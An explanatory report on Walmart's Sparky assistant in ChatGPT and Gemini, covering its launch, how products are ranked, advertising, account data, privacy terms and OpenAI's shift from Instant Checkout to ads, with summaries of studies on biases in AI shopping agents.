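There is weak evidence against an early launch. Gemini Spark, which is unrelated to Sparky despite the name, is a Google agent that carries out tasks for users. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) lists outside apps that the agent could use, including the grocery service Instacart, the restaurant booking service OpenTable and the property site Zillow, but it does not list Walmart. However, the list ends on 17 July, and Sparky could have been available in ordinary Gemini chats without connecting to Gemini Spark.

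### What shoppers could use by late 2026

Walmart's app inside ChatGPT was available in web browsers on 24 March, and OpenAI promised versions for its iPhone and Android apps "to follow shortly". Whether and when those versions arrived is unconfirmed.

Reports disagree about who could use Sparky in ChatGPT at first. Albu wrote on launch day that it was for paying ChatGPT subscribers and that free users should get it later in the spring. PPC Land listed free users alongside Plus and Pro subscribers, but it was reporting on the interview from the week before. OpenAI gave free users a general update that week to how ChatGPT displays and compares products, which is easy to confuse with the Sparky launch. Albu's version is more likely to be right because it is later and more specific. Whether free users got access in the spring as expected is also unconfirmed. This matters because a subscriber-only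 feature would reach only a small part of ChatGPT's audience.

The app seems to offer far more than the 200,000 products in the pilot. According to Shopifreaks, GeekSeller, a software company for online merchants, observed that the app included items that outside sellers ship themselves. If so, ChatGPT users could buy the marketplace goods that Walmart had planned to leave out of Gemini at first. However, one company's observation doesn't establish how much of the marketplace the app includes.

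The January plan for Gemini included Sam's Club products and membership benefits, and Walmart had also mentioned Sam's Club when it first announced its deal with OpenAI, but the March announcement described only a Walmart environment. Sam's Club members may have gained access to something similar in ChatGPT since then, but no launch is confirmed.

Both chatbot versions were initially for the United States. Walmart planned to take the Gemini version to other countries later, but didn't name them or give dates. It has already expanded Sparky abroad within its own services. *Walmart Canada launches AI shopping assistant Sparky* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported the Canadian launch on 30 October, more than a year after the American one. *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026) also described an expansion to Mexico. These launches don't mean that Canadians or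 Mexicans can use Sparky in ChatGPT or Gemini.

Danker told investors that Sparky would appear in ChatGPT, Gemini "and anybody else that we ever integrate with". According to Albu, Walmart was talking to Anthropic in March about adding Sparky to its chatbot, Claude. There was no confirmed agreement by early December.

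## Who decides which products the shopper sees?

ChatGPT chooses whether a Walmart product appears in its reply and how prominently. Once the shopper opens Sparky, Sparky selects which other items to show and in what order. Walmart controls only Sparky's choices, and a shopper who sees no Walmart product in ChatGPT's reply has little reason to open Sparky.

### The argument over disintermediation

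On 4 March 2026, Simeon Gutman, a retail analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, asked Danker whether shopping inside ChatGPT wasn't disintermediation. According to the Walmart transcript, Danker replied, "I would argue it's intermediation," because Sparky would soon replace native checkout. When Gutman repeated "intermediation" as a question, Danker switched to "more unified".

"Intermediation" was an odd word to choose because using it concedes part of Gutman's point. A shop is already an intermediary between manufacturers and shoppers. With Sparky in ChatGPT, Walmart keeps that role, but ChatGPT now sits between Walmart and the shopper. That's better for Walmart than Instant Checkout, where it mostly filled orders, but worse than having the shopper come straight to its app.

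Gutman then asked why a chatbot would pick Walmart over other retailers. Danker gave four reasons: an enormous range, low prices, fast delivery, and trust that the right product will arrive and that Walmart will take it back if it doesn't suit. Chatbots need people to keep using them, so they have to show products that people are happy with. Danker concluded that the chatbots' incentives match the customer's "when they show Walmart", and said that Walmart already appeared "quite a lot" in ChatGPT.

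The range argument has some merit, because with half a billion items Walmart has something to offer for almost any request. But a retailer that size would appear often even if ChatGPT picked products at random, and Danker didn't say how often Walmart appeared above its rivals. Amazon could also make much the same argument. In January 2026, PPC Land's *Walmart Connect bets on AI agents to reshape retail advertising* reported that Amazon was blocking outside AI agents. This may have helped Walmart, but Amazon could lift the block.

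A bigger problem is that OpenAI sets the ranking rules and can change them. Danker relied on Walmart's merits and didn't mention any promise from OpenAI to show its products. OpenAI may also come to care about more than the shopper's satisfaction. PPC Land reported that it began testing advertisements in February 2026, with Walmart's rival Target among the early advertisers. The product results were unsponsored, so Target's ads didn't buy it a place in them. But a company can depend on satisfied, returning shoppers and still sell placement, as Walmart does with the top places in its own search results.

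### Eight products in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how much a low price sways an AI model. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked a model to look at the page and choose one product for a typical person who had given no particular requirements. The test covered eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines.

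The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because the labels were random, better products were no more likely to have one, so the researchers could measure the effect of the label itself.

They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score based on its price, rating, position, labels and general appeal. The chance of choosing product *j* is

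P(*j*) = e^(score of *j*) / sum of e^(score) over all eight products.

Adding *b* to a product's score therefore multiplies its odds by e^*b*. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.897 to the score, multiplying the odds by about 6.7. A product that Gemini chose 10% of the time had odds of 1 to 9. The label raised those odds to 6.7 to 9, or a chance of about 43%.

The table shows how each change, made on its own, affects such a product. The price and row figures come from applying the same formula to the published coefficients.

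| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The evidence for Danker's argument is mixed. All three models preferred cheaper products, but being 10% cheaper helped a product less than being in the top row. When otherwise identical products differed only slightly in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time. Price mattered much more when the researchers told the models to prioritise it, so a shopper who asks for the cheapest carpet cleaner should get an answer that gives more weight to price.

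Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Position still mattered when they received a ranked list of product data, which is closer than a web page to how a chatbot might receive a retailer's catalogue.

Preferences also changed between versions of the same model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one, and how often it chose each product changed substantially. A retailer could lose sales from such a change without anyone at the AI company intending it.

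Walmart has some influence before the handoff because it writes the product information it sends to OpenAI. Allouah and colleagues asked an AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the model doing the shopping, without inventing features. The rewrites raised the product's share of choices by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. About three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Other retailers can rewrite their descriptions too, so any advantage might not last.

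### Restaurants that answer first

*Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), found much less position bias. It simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might search for a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating. It could then message the restaurants' agents, receive offers and pay for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

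To test for position bias, the researchers listed three identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both clearly favored certain positions in the mock shop, but here they chose almost evenly among the three. Perhaps position mattered less because the agents could ask questions before deciding, whereas in the mock shop they had to choose from what was on the page.

Agents strongly favored the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, with the first offer winning 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

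Increasing the number of businesses in an agent's search results from 3 to 100 reduced the benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspected that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor early offer. Some agents, including GPT-4o, also fell for false claims in business descriptions, such as invented awards, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

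### When a person makes the final choice

In both studies, the AI model chose what to buy, whereas in ChatGPT it shows several products and a person picks one. *Preference Is Not Permission*, an experiment from October 2026, treats this difference as a matter of degree. It gives a shopping agent a series of possible actions: recommending a product, shortlisting it, adding it to a basket, checking out and buying it. One version of the experiment includes an instruction to complete the purchase, and another leaves it out. ChatGPT and Sparky can help with most of those steps, but the shopper still decides whether to pay.

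The mock-shop results on position, labels and descriptions probably carry over in part, because they concern which products a model picks out. If ChatGPT leaves Walmart's carpet cleaner off its shortlist, the shopper can't choose it there. The results on missed bargains matter less, since a person who sees two similar bottles at $12 and $11 can pick the cheaper one. The first-offer bias hardly applies to someone comparing products side by side.

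A person won't necessarily correct the model's biases, though. Allouah and colleagues note that people also favour products near the top of a page and those a shop endorses, so a shopper might tap the first product ChatGPT shows. Neither study measured how people choose from a model's shortlist, so the size of this effect is unknown. Both also tested models from 2025, which AI companies have since replaced. Newer models in the mock-shop study followed instructions better and made fewer obvious mistakes, but their choices still depended strongly on where products appeared on the page.

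Bansal and colleagues thought their results favoured designs in which AI helps people decide rather than deciding for them, particularly for expensive purchases.

### How brands pay Walmart for placement

After the handoff, the order of products is worth money to Walmart because its advertising business, Walmart Connect, auctions places in search results. Walmart Connect's *Introduction to Sponsored Products*, a guide for advertisers in Canada, explains that the winner depends on both the bid and the product's relevance to the search. It is a first-price auction, so winners pay what they bid, but only when someone clicks. If a carpet-cleaner maker wins with a bid of 90 cents and 100 people click, it owes $90, regardless of how many of them buy the cleaner.

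Since June 2025, brands have been able to buy the top two places in Walmart's results when shoppers search for a rival by name, according to Walmart Connect's *Product Release Notes*. PPC Land reported that every Walmart search in one set of tracked queries returned sponsored products in the second and third quarters of 2025.

Walmart's advertising revenue rose 46% to $6.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, partly because it had bought the television maker VIZIO. Amazon is still far ahead, with $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. But Gutman described retail media as "big dollars, big margin", and in November 2026, *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) listed advertising, e-commerce and paid memberships as areas Walmart was shifting towards.

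Walmart first tested advertisements in Sparky in autumn 2025. In January 2026, EMARKETER's *Walmart bets on agentic AI with advertising assistant, Sparky ads* described the advertisements as officially running after a short pilot, while PYMNTS's *Walmart Rolls Out Agentic Advertiser Assistant* reported that Walmart planned to keep testing formats. Both could be true if Walmart was selling some advertisements while testing others.

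Advertisers were interested but cautious. Mike O'Donnell of the commerce agency Flywheel told Digiday in *Walmart Connect takes a play out of the Amazon playbook* that a lack of visibility had made some of them hesitate. A brand that buys a place in search results can run the search and see where it appears, but it's harder to check a conversation that differs for every shopper.

### Does the advertising income travel?

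Danker argued to Gutman that Walmart's advertising business "travels neatly" with Sparky into ChatGPT. Advertisers pay Walmart to generate sales, and Sparky can choose and order products there just as it does in Walmart's app.

The analyst Eric Seufert argued that agentic commerce in general conflicts with retailers' wish to control the customer relationship and make money from their data through advertising, PPC Land reported. Walmart's embedded assistant answers this objection by letting the company keep at least some of both.

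Walmart probably can't sell its most valuable advertising space in ChatGPT. On Walmart's site, a brand can pay to appear at the top when someone searches for "carpet cleaner". In ChatGPT, the shopper searches first, sees a list in which Walmart has no places to sell, and taps a particular cleaner before Sparky opens. Walmart could still charge a brand to suggest a brush, or to show a rival cleaner next to the one the shopper tapped. The rival's maker might pay less for that than to reach someone who hasn't yet picked a product.

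Walmart could still make more money overall. Danker expected ChatGPT to bring purchases that people wouldn't otherwise have made at Walmart, and even a cheap advertisement shown to one of those shoppers adds income. But if those people would otherwise have searched in Walmart's app, a less valuable suggestion may replace a top search placement.

All of this also depends on OpenAI allowing ads in Sparky's window. The January and February 2026 reports cover Walmart's own app, before Sparky opened in ChatGPT. Danker's claim was a forecast, and it isn't confirmed that Walmart has since shown any paid placements in ChatGPT. Danker expected advertisers' needs to count even when an AI agent chooses the product, although a "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen in the mock shop.

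### What shoppers are told

Two accounts describe advertising in Sparky, but neither covers Sparky inside another company's chatbot, so it's unclear what a shopper in ChatGPT would see. Market Realist's *Walmart is quietly looking to cash in on AI* (2026) reports that ads appear in Walmart's app as "sponsored prompts" when people ask for recommendations. ASD Online's *Walmart's Sparky AI* (2026) described the ads as part of the assistant's advice and called the change "potentially controversial". The two accounts are compatible, because an ad can carry a label and still read like advice.

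Labeling sponsored products would matter more inside a chatbot. Someone who knows that ChatGPT's product results are unsponsored might assume the same about the suggestions they see after tapping through to Sparky. The switch is also easy to miss because Sparky can take on the look of the chatbot around it. A clear "Sponsored" label on each paid item would prevent most of this confusion.

### Paper plates with no brand

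Sparky has the most influence over product choice when shoppers don't name a brand. Searching for paper plates in Walmart's app brings up a page of options, but when a shopper photographs a handwritten list that just says "paper plates", Sparky picks a product and adds it to the basket.

Sparky chooses products based on past purchases first, and makes its own recommendations for items the customer has never bought. The basket in Walmart's example began with a $16.99 set of 100 Christmas paper plates and napkins, which made up about a quarter of the total. Rijo pointed out that Walmart hadn't said whether any of Sparky's picks were paid advertisements. *Walmart's Sparky AI Shopping Agent Makes Holiday Magic Real* (Ohlemeier, 2026) carried Walmart's own description of the feature, which tells customers to "watch Sparky do all the work" and doesn't mention advertising.

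This is the Sparky feature closest to the mock-shop experiment, because the software chooses one product for each line. The customer can still swap the plates before paying. But checking nine items against the alternatives would use up much of the time the feature saves, so many people will probably accept most of what it chooses.

Using past purchases suits customers who want the same thing again, and it favours brands they already buy. A new brand of rubbish bag has a chance mainly when the customer has never bought rubbish bags or their usual ones are out of stock, as the Glad bags were in Walmart's example. If Walmart ever sells placement in these baskets, rival brands would pay most to appear in those two situations.

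## Who holds the shopper's account, data and payment?

Sparky can choose a customer's usual rubbish bags because Walmart has a record of that customer's past purchases. Walmart had such records during the Instant Checkout pilot too, but a purchase in ChatGPT needed only an address and a card. Signing in to Sparky greatly increases what Walmart can connect to a shopper in ChatGPT, but makes much less difference to who is responsible for the order.

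### Instant Checkout and Sparky compared

The table is based on OpenAI's description of Instant Checkout, Danker's account of the Sparky design, and the 6 May version of Walmart's Terms of Use (Walmart, 2026), which predates a September revision. The last column shows who is responsible for a problem under each arrangement.

| | Instant Checkout | Sparky in ChatGPT | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
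| Sign-in | ChatGPT account only | ChatGPT account linked to a Walmart account | OpenAI for the ChatGPT account, Walmart for its own |
| Payment details | Payment provider gives Walmart a one-time token | Walmart account, which can store cards | The seller for refunds, the card issuer for disputed charges |
| Delivery address | Shopper confirms it in ChatGPT, which sends it to Walmart | Walmart account | Walmart or the outside seller |
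| Order record | Walmart, though the details also pass through ChatGPT | Walmart; OpenAI's access is unconfirmed | Walmart or the outside seller |
| Membership benefits | Walmart holds the membership; no benefits in the chat are confirmed | Walmart applies them after sign-in | Walmart |
| Returns and customer service | Walmart or the outside seller | Walmart or the outside seller | Walmart or the outside seller |
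| Purchase history | Walmart, apparently without using it in the chat | Walmart, which uses it for suggestions | Walmart |

Under Instant Checkout, Walmart was already what OpenAI called the "merchant of record", the business that sells the goods and deals with refunds. The Paypers (2026) described OpenAI's retreat from Instant Checkout as handing responsibility for transactions back to retailers, which is true only of the checkout page. A shopper with a leaking bottle of carpet cleaner had to go to Walmart then, and still does with Sparky. Sparky should make this easier, because the order belongs to a Walmart account from the start.

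Some shoppers in the pilot had a second record of their purchase. According to Link's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*, people who paid with Link, Stripe's digital wallet, could see it in their Link account, marked as made "via" ChatGPT.

Under Walmart's terms, outside sellers on its marketplace handle shipping and customer service for their own products, and customers can return those products only to the seller. Someone who buys a supplement through Sparky expecting to return it at a nearby Walmart may instead have to send it to a company they don't know. This could happen fairly often if GeekSeller was right that the ChatGPT app includes marketplace goods.

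Someone who got into a shopper's ChatGPT account might be able to reach their linked Walmart account through Sparky, and that account may hold several saved cards. An Instant Checkout token, by contrast, worked only once, at one shop, up to a set amount. It's unclear whether Walmart requires another check before payment. Its terms make customers responsible for keeping their accounts secure and disclaim liability for losses from unauthorised use, although the customer's agreement with their card issuer still applies.

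### When the advice is wrong

Suppose the shopper who has started taking a GLP-1 drug can't digest lactose and asks Sparky for a suitable protein powder. Sparky suggests one made from whey, and the shopper finds out about the whey after drinking it.

In its terms, Walmart accepts no liability for inaccurate information from its AI features and expects customers to check the answers before buying. If a product isn't as described, the customer's only remedy is to return it unused, which doesn't help someone who has already opened it. Walmart also disclaims responsibility for other companies' platforms, which presumably covers a mistake ChatGPT made before the handoff. OpenAI likewise takes no responsibility for how outside apps behave, according to OraCore's *OpenAI service terms put app risk on users*.

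These disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows, and Walmart might well refund the powder anyway to keep the customer. But a customer who wanted to pursue a claim would generally have to use individual arbitration or small claims court.

These terms probably cover Sparky wherever it appears, including inside ChatGPT, because they apply to services that Walmart offers through the servers behind its sites. But this isn't certain, since Walmart defines its apps as the official ones for iPhone and Android, and its definition of covered services doesn't mention other companies' chatbots.

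### What Walmart gains from a signed-in shopper

In March, Gutman summed up the plan by saying that Sparky "controls data and the user experience" after the handoff, and Danker agreed.

Walmart's information about shoppers goes well beyond their online orders. TooLongDidntRead's *Walmart Privacy Notice* (2026) reproduces the July version of the notice, which allows Walmart to combine information from its stores, its websites, Sam's Club and outside companies. For example, if a customer has tyres fitted at a Walmart car service centre and gives a phone number when paying, Walmart can use the number to connect the visit to the customer's online account. Its records of car services may include the car's make, model, year and odometer reading, so Sparky might not have to ask what car the customer drives the next time they need tyres.

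Walmart's notice also lists household income, number of children and family health among the data it may collect. Walmart may infer customers' preferences, "intelligence, and aptitudes". It doesn't collect every category for every customer, and the notice doesn't specify which ones Sparky uses.

The open basket and the membership are more obviously useful to the shopper. Danker told investors that most of Walmart's orders come from members. A member who buys without signing in may miss lower fees and prices, which is a good reason to leave ChatGPT and use Walmart's app.

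An account also helps Walmart reach the shopper again. Walmart can send marketing by email, app notification and post unless the customer opts out, but it needs consent for automated calls and texts. It shares personal information with publishers and social media companies to advertise on their sites. Someone who bought protein powder through ChatGPT could later see an ad for more on a news site, with no further involvement from OpenAI. Customers can turn off Walmart's interest-based ads in their account settings, and in many states they can opt out of the sale or sharing of their data.

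Instant Checkout gave Walmart some of this information because Walmart needed the buyer's details to deliver the order. Signing in also reliably links those details to everything else on the buyer's account.

### What OpenAI and Google still learn

OpenAI has the conversation from before the handoff, including the question about the weight-loss drug. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, a connected app may receive relevant parts of the conversation, along with the user's IP address, device information and approximate location. If the user has turned on Memory, which lets ChatGPT remember things between chats, the app may also receive relevant memories.

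OpenAI's rules allow Sparky to be told, when it opens, that the shopper is taking a GLP-1 drug or can't digest lactose. This doesn't mean it is told, because different apps receive different information and OpenAI's page doesn't mention Walmart.

ChatGPT can also use what an app returns to answer questions and, where OpenAI permits it, to create new memories. If Sparky returned a list of protein powders, ChatGPT could use that list later in the conversation or, where permitted, in a memory. In an earlier help article, *Apps in ChatGPT and the Apps SDK*, OpenAI said it might train its models on information from apps if a user on a free or personal paid plan had left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. The newer page applies that setting to "eligible conversation content" and adds that some apps have further restrictions.

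OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* says that OpenAI doesn't train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps or use that data to target ads. There are exceptions, including for anything that appears in ChatGPT's response. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI makes a similar promise for Walmart data.

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI sees messages to Sparky, the contents of the basket or completed orders. The general page covers information that an app "returns", but doesn't specify whether this includes what a shopper types or buys inside the app's own window. ChatGPT's model receives the results of any search it requests from Walmart's server, but it needn't handle what the shopper taps in Sparky's window. OpenAI might still keep a record of those taps.

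Walmart's Privacy Notice doesn't resolve this either. Its sections on collecting and disclosing data don't name ChatGPT or Gemini. Walmart says only that outside services it links to or builds into its sites may follow their own privacy practices.

OpenAI probably learns less about purchases through Sparky than it did through Instant Checkout. With Instant Checkout, ChatGPT displayed the total and sent Walmart the order, so OpenAI's systems had to handle the item, price and address. With Sparky, the shopper pays in Walmart's system, and Walmart has no obvious need to send OpenAI the receipt.

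Users can disconnect the Walmart app, which stops future access through that connection. Disconnecting doesn't delete the order history in their Walmart account. It also doesn't delete old chats or memories, which users have to remove separately.

Even less is known about Gemini. Google would have the conversation that led to the purchase, but what it would see after the handoff is unconfirmed. *Shopping Protocols for AI Agents* describes functions for linking accounts and managing orders in the Universal Commerce Protocol, the standard behind Walmart's January plan. Companies could exchange order information through the protocol, but it isn't known whether Walmart and Google would. Google's access is clearer with Universal Cart, because Google runs the basket and must know what is in it.

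### Health questions and shopping history

Someone who already buys groceries from Walmart every week gives up little privacy by signing in and saves some effort. Walmart already has their address, probably their card, and a long list of their purchases. It would also learn about any new purchase from Walmart, such as protein powder, however they bought it.

Shoppers' questions reveal more than their purchases. Protein powder could be for a bodybuilder, a vegetarian or someone recovering from an illness. "I've just started taking a GLP-1 drug" is much less ambiguous, and a shopper might never have said it to a shop assistant. Walmart could combine it with years of grocery orders and infer, for example, when the shopper's appetite changed.

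No source shows Walmart making that inference, but its policies could allow it. Its Privacy Notice lists conversations with its chatbots among the data Walmart collects, and allows the company to use personal information for targeted advertising and AI training. Walmart may also use sensitive information to make inferences and promote products, with consent where the law requires it. Its pharmacies have separate privacy notices, so these policies don't show that Sparky can look up a customer's prescriptions.

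Keeping chatbot conversations is also common. ConductAtlas' *Walmart collects communications content* (2026) found similar clauses at 286 of the 343 services it tracks. Under its May terms, Walmart might not keep what customers write to its AI features confidential, and can use it, along with their purchase history, to improve those features and answer other users. In September, Walmart widened its right to train AI on what customers submit, according to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Walmart Terms of Use* (2026).

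In the same May terms, Walmart tells customers not to "share any sensitive or personal data" with the AI features. The advice is sensible but doesn't fit how Walmart promotes Sparky. In March, Danker suggested to investors that an agent could explain how treating a fever differs between a three-year-old and a five-year-old, and said Sparky was "very excited to help with all of these things". A parent asking about that would have to mention a child's age and illness. Walmart also warns customers in the terms not to use the answers to make health decisions.

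Speaking to Sparky also creates a record. The tracker TooLongDidntRead reported that Walmart updated its notice in August to disclose that it receives a text transcript when customers use their voice. Walmart captures speech only after the customer turns on a voice feature, and doesn't use it for biometric analysis. The tracker recommended typing searches instead, but Walmart also collects search activity.

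Tech Brew (2026) said that, in general, connecting an app to ChatGPT gives both of them more data. Biometric Update's *With Gemini integration, Walmart joins effort* was harsher, comparing Walmart's planned assistant in Gemini to a "nosy virtual Walmart employee" who is linked to the customer's wallet and could start purchases. The "nosy" part is fair, but the part about the wallet and purchases applies less to Sparky in ChatGPT, where the shopper still decides whether to pay.

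Shoppers can avoid much of the problem by asking ChatGPT the health question and then buying the powder separately in Walmart's app. Walmart would learn what they bought, but not what they asked ChatGPT. But they would lose most of the convenience of having Sparky in the chat.

### The dispute over personalised prices

The same combination of private questions and purchase records raised a fear about prices. On 11 January 2026, the day Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, Lindsay Owens posted an accusation that the company was planning "personalized upselling", according to PPC Land's *Google's shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate*. Owens, who runs the consumer-focused economics think tank Groundwork Collaborative, defined the term as analysing people's chat data and using it to overcharge them. The post had nearly 400,000 views by the time TechCrunch published *A consumer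 watchdog issued a warning about Google's AI agent shopping protocol*.

Search Engine Journal reported that Owens's evidence was a line about "cross-sell and upsell modules" in the protocol's public roadmap. Senator Elizabeth Warren took up the criticism and accused Google of using people's data to help retailers "trick you into spending more money".

Google replied that the claims about pricing were inaccurate and that it strictly prohibits merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) noted that Google already had a policy of suspending merchants who changed their prices at checkout.

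Google was right that the roadmap line doesn't show a plan to overcharge anyone. Upselling normally means persuading a customer to buy a more expensive product. Cross-selling means suggesting something to go with a purchase, which Danker had openly described Sparky doing. Suggesting an HDMI cable with a television is useful, but using someone's health worries to sell them a $60 powder instead of a $30 one would be closer to what Warren feared. Google's price rule doesn't prevent either practice, because neither changes a product's price.

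Google's rule may also let Walmart charge some shoppers more than others. Suppose Walmart decided from someone's history that they would pay $14 for a $12 bottle of carpet cleaner. If it charged them $14 only in Gemini, it would break the rule. If it also charged them $14 whenever they signed in to Walmart's website, the prices would match, and the rule as Google stated it wouldn't obviously apply. The rule covers prices shown on Google, so it wouldn't protect someone using Sparky in ChatGPT.

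There is no evidence that Walmart uses personal data to set a different price for each customer. In its Privacy Notice, Walmart promises not to charge people different prices for exercising their privacy rights, which is narrower than a promise never to base prices on personal data. Its May terms allow prices to differ between its website, apps and stores, but don't mention individual pricing. If Walmart did start setting individual prices, a signed-in shopper who compared Gemini with Walmart's website would see the same price in both places. They would have to sign out or compare prices with another customer to notice the difference.

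## How did the AI companies and other retailers respond?

Sparky moved checkout back to Walmart, so OpenAI could no longer charge a commission on each sale. OpenAI doesn't seem to have resisted. It was already withdrawing Instant Checkout from other shops, and by the end of 2026 its advertising sales were far larger than its commissions had ever been. But Google and Microsoft backed checkout inside their own chatbots, and some retailers signed up.

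### OpenAI's commission plan

In September 2025 OpenAI planned to earn a fee on every completed purchase, starting with Etsy's sellers and then adding more than a million shops that run on Shopify. The plan depended on shops joining, and ChatGPT's rankings gave them a reason to. When several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them by price, availability, quality and whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI said in the same notice that Instant Checkout items got no preference in product results. Both statements can be true if enabling the feature affected only how merchants selling an identical item were ranked against each other. That ranking would still have mattered to shops that sold the same products as many competitors.

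OpenAI had promised a million Shopify merchants, but hardly any joined. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors on 3 March 2026 that only around a dozen were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. About a month earlier, Shopify had told the research firm Forrester that the number for ChatGPT was closer to 30, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*.

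Quartz (2026) partly attributed the low numbers to the 4% fee. That may be right, though Shopify merchants didn't start paying it until late January. Forrester pointed to problems with stock. Merchants hadn't set aside goods to sell in ChatGPT, which got its product information from shops' websites or from data that shops sent. ChatGPT sometimes showed sold-out items, or exclusive products that a shop had never meant to sell through a chatbot.

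Shoppers also showed little interest. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) put the "Buy" button's conversion rate at less than 1%, against an industry average of 3–4%, though, as with Walmart's figure, the two rates may count shoppers differently. Forrester also found that among adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly used AI chatbots for answers, completing a purchase was the least common of the uses it asked about. Researching a product was one of the two most common.

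### Was OpenAI already leaving?

WIRED published Walmart's conversion figure on 18 March 2026, and OpenAI announced its new approach to shopping six days later. The timing alone does not show that Walmart's complaints ended Instant Checkout.

OpenAI had started to cut back its commerce plans before then. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (9 March 2026) notes signs of a slowdown in February. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the removal of Instant Checkout to 4 March. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps* reports that by 11 March OpenAI was shifting its efforts to retailers' own ChatGPT apps, which a spokesperson said would give merchants more control.

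Danker told investors on 4 March that Walmart's version of Instant Checkout was still running and would be gone within a month, so that date can't mark the last sale. OpenAI's documentation still listed Instant Checkout as available to approved partners after the company's 24 March announcement, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. OpenAI probably stopped adding shops before it phased out the existing ones.

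Walmart may still have influenced the decision. Its orders passed through ChatGPT, so OpenAI could see how the pilot was selling long before WIRED published the results. Danker's remark on 4 March also shows that Walmart already had a replacement. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) described the return to merchants' own checkouts as a joint decision by merchants and OpenAI. Mishra's *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* (2026) summarised a CNBC report in similar terms.

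The most likely explanation is that OpenAI and Walmart made the change together. OpenAI had few merchants and few buyers, which was reason enough to stop, and Walmart had expected something more integrated since November 2025.

Forrester also pointed out that Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI on 27 February, less than a week before the date Forrester gives for the removal. There is no evidence that the investment caused the retreat, though OpenAI might well have lost interest in signing up small shops when it was about to work with the largest online one. A simpler explanation is that few merchants were taking part, a dozen by Finkelstein's count.

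### What Shopify merchants got instead

Shops on Shopify now sell through a browser that opens inside ChatGPT. Someone who asks for a handmade mug, for example, can tap one from a small pottery and pay on the pottery's own online store. According to OpenAI, Shopify sends the product data to ChatGPT automatically, so the pottery doesn't have to do any work.

This is much closer to an ordinary link than to Sparky. The potter again has a page with a brand name, other mugs and a basket, but a new customer may have to type in an address and card details that ChatGPT could have supplied under Instant Checkout. The potter presumably no longer pays the 4% fee, which applied to purchases through ChatGPT's own checkout.

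Larger retailers could build apps, as Walmart did, but apps didn't succeed immediately either. By the end of March, ChatGPT had more than 300 app integrations, but Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported that they were hidden away. Hesitant partners had also limited what the apps could do. Shopify decided not to build one, according to Shopifreaks.

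### From commission to advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026, a few weeks before it dropped Instant Checkout. PPC Land reported that brands at first had to commit at least $200,000. In May, OpenAI opened a self-service system and let advertisers pay by the click, as it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026).

Retailers were already sending OpenAI their product lists so that ChatGPT could give accurate prices and availability. Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI would also use these lists to generate ads for up to a million products per advertiser. The ads appear below ChatGPT's answer with a "sponsored" label. Digiday concluded that OpenAI was still pursuing shopping but now planned to make money from retailers' advertising budgets rather than a share of their sales.

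ChatGPT's advertising revenue grew quickly. In the spring, the advertising test was on pace to bring in more than $100 million a year, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the annual pace at $1 billion by 31 August, with advertisements in more than 40 countries. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the pace had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

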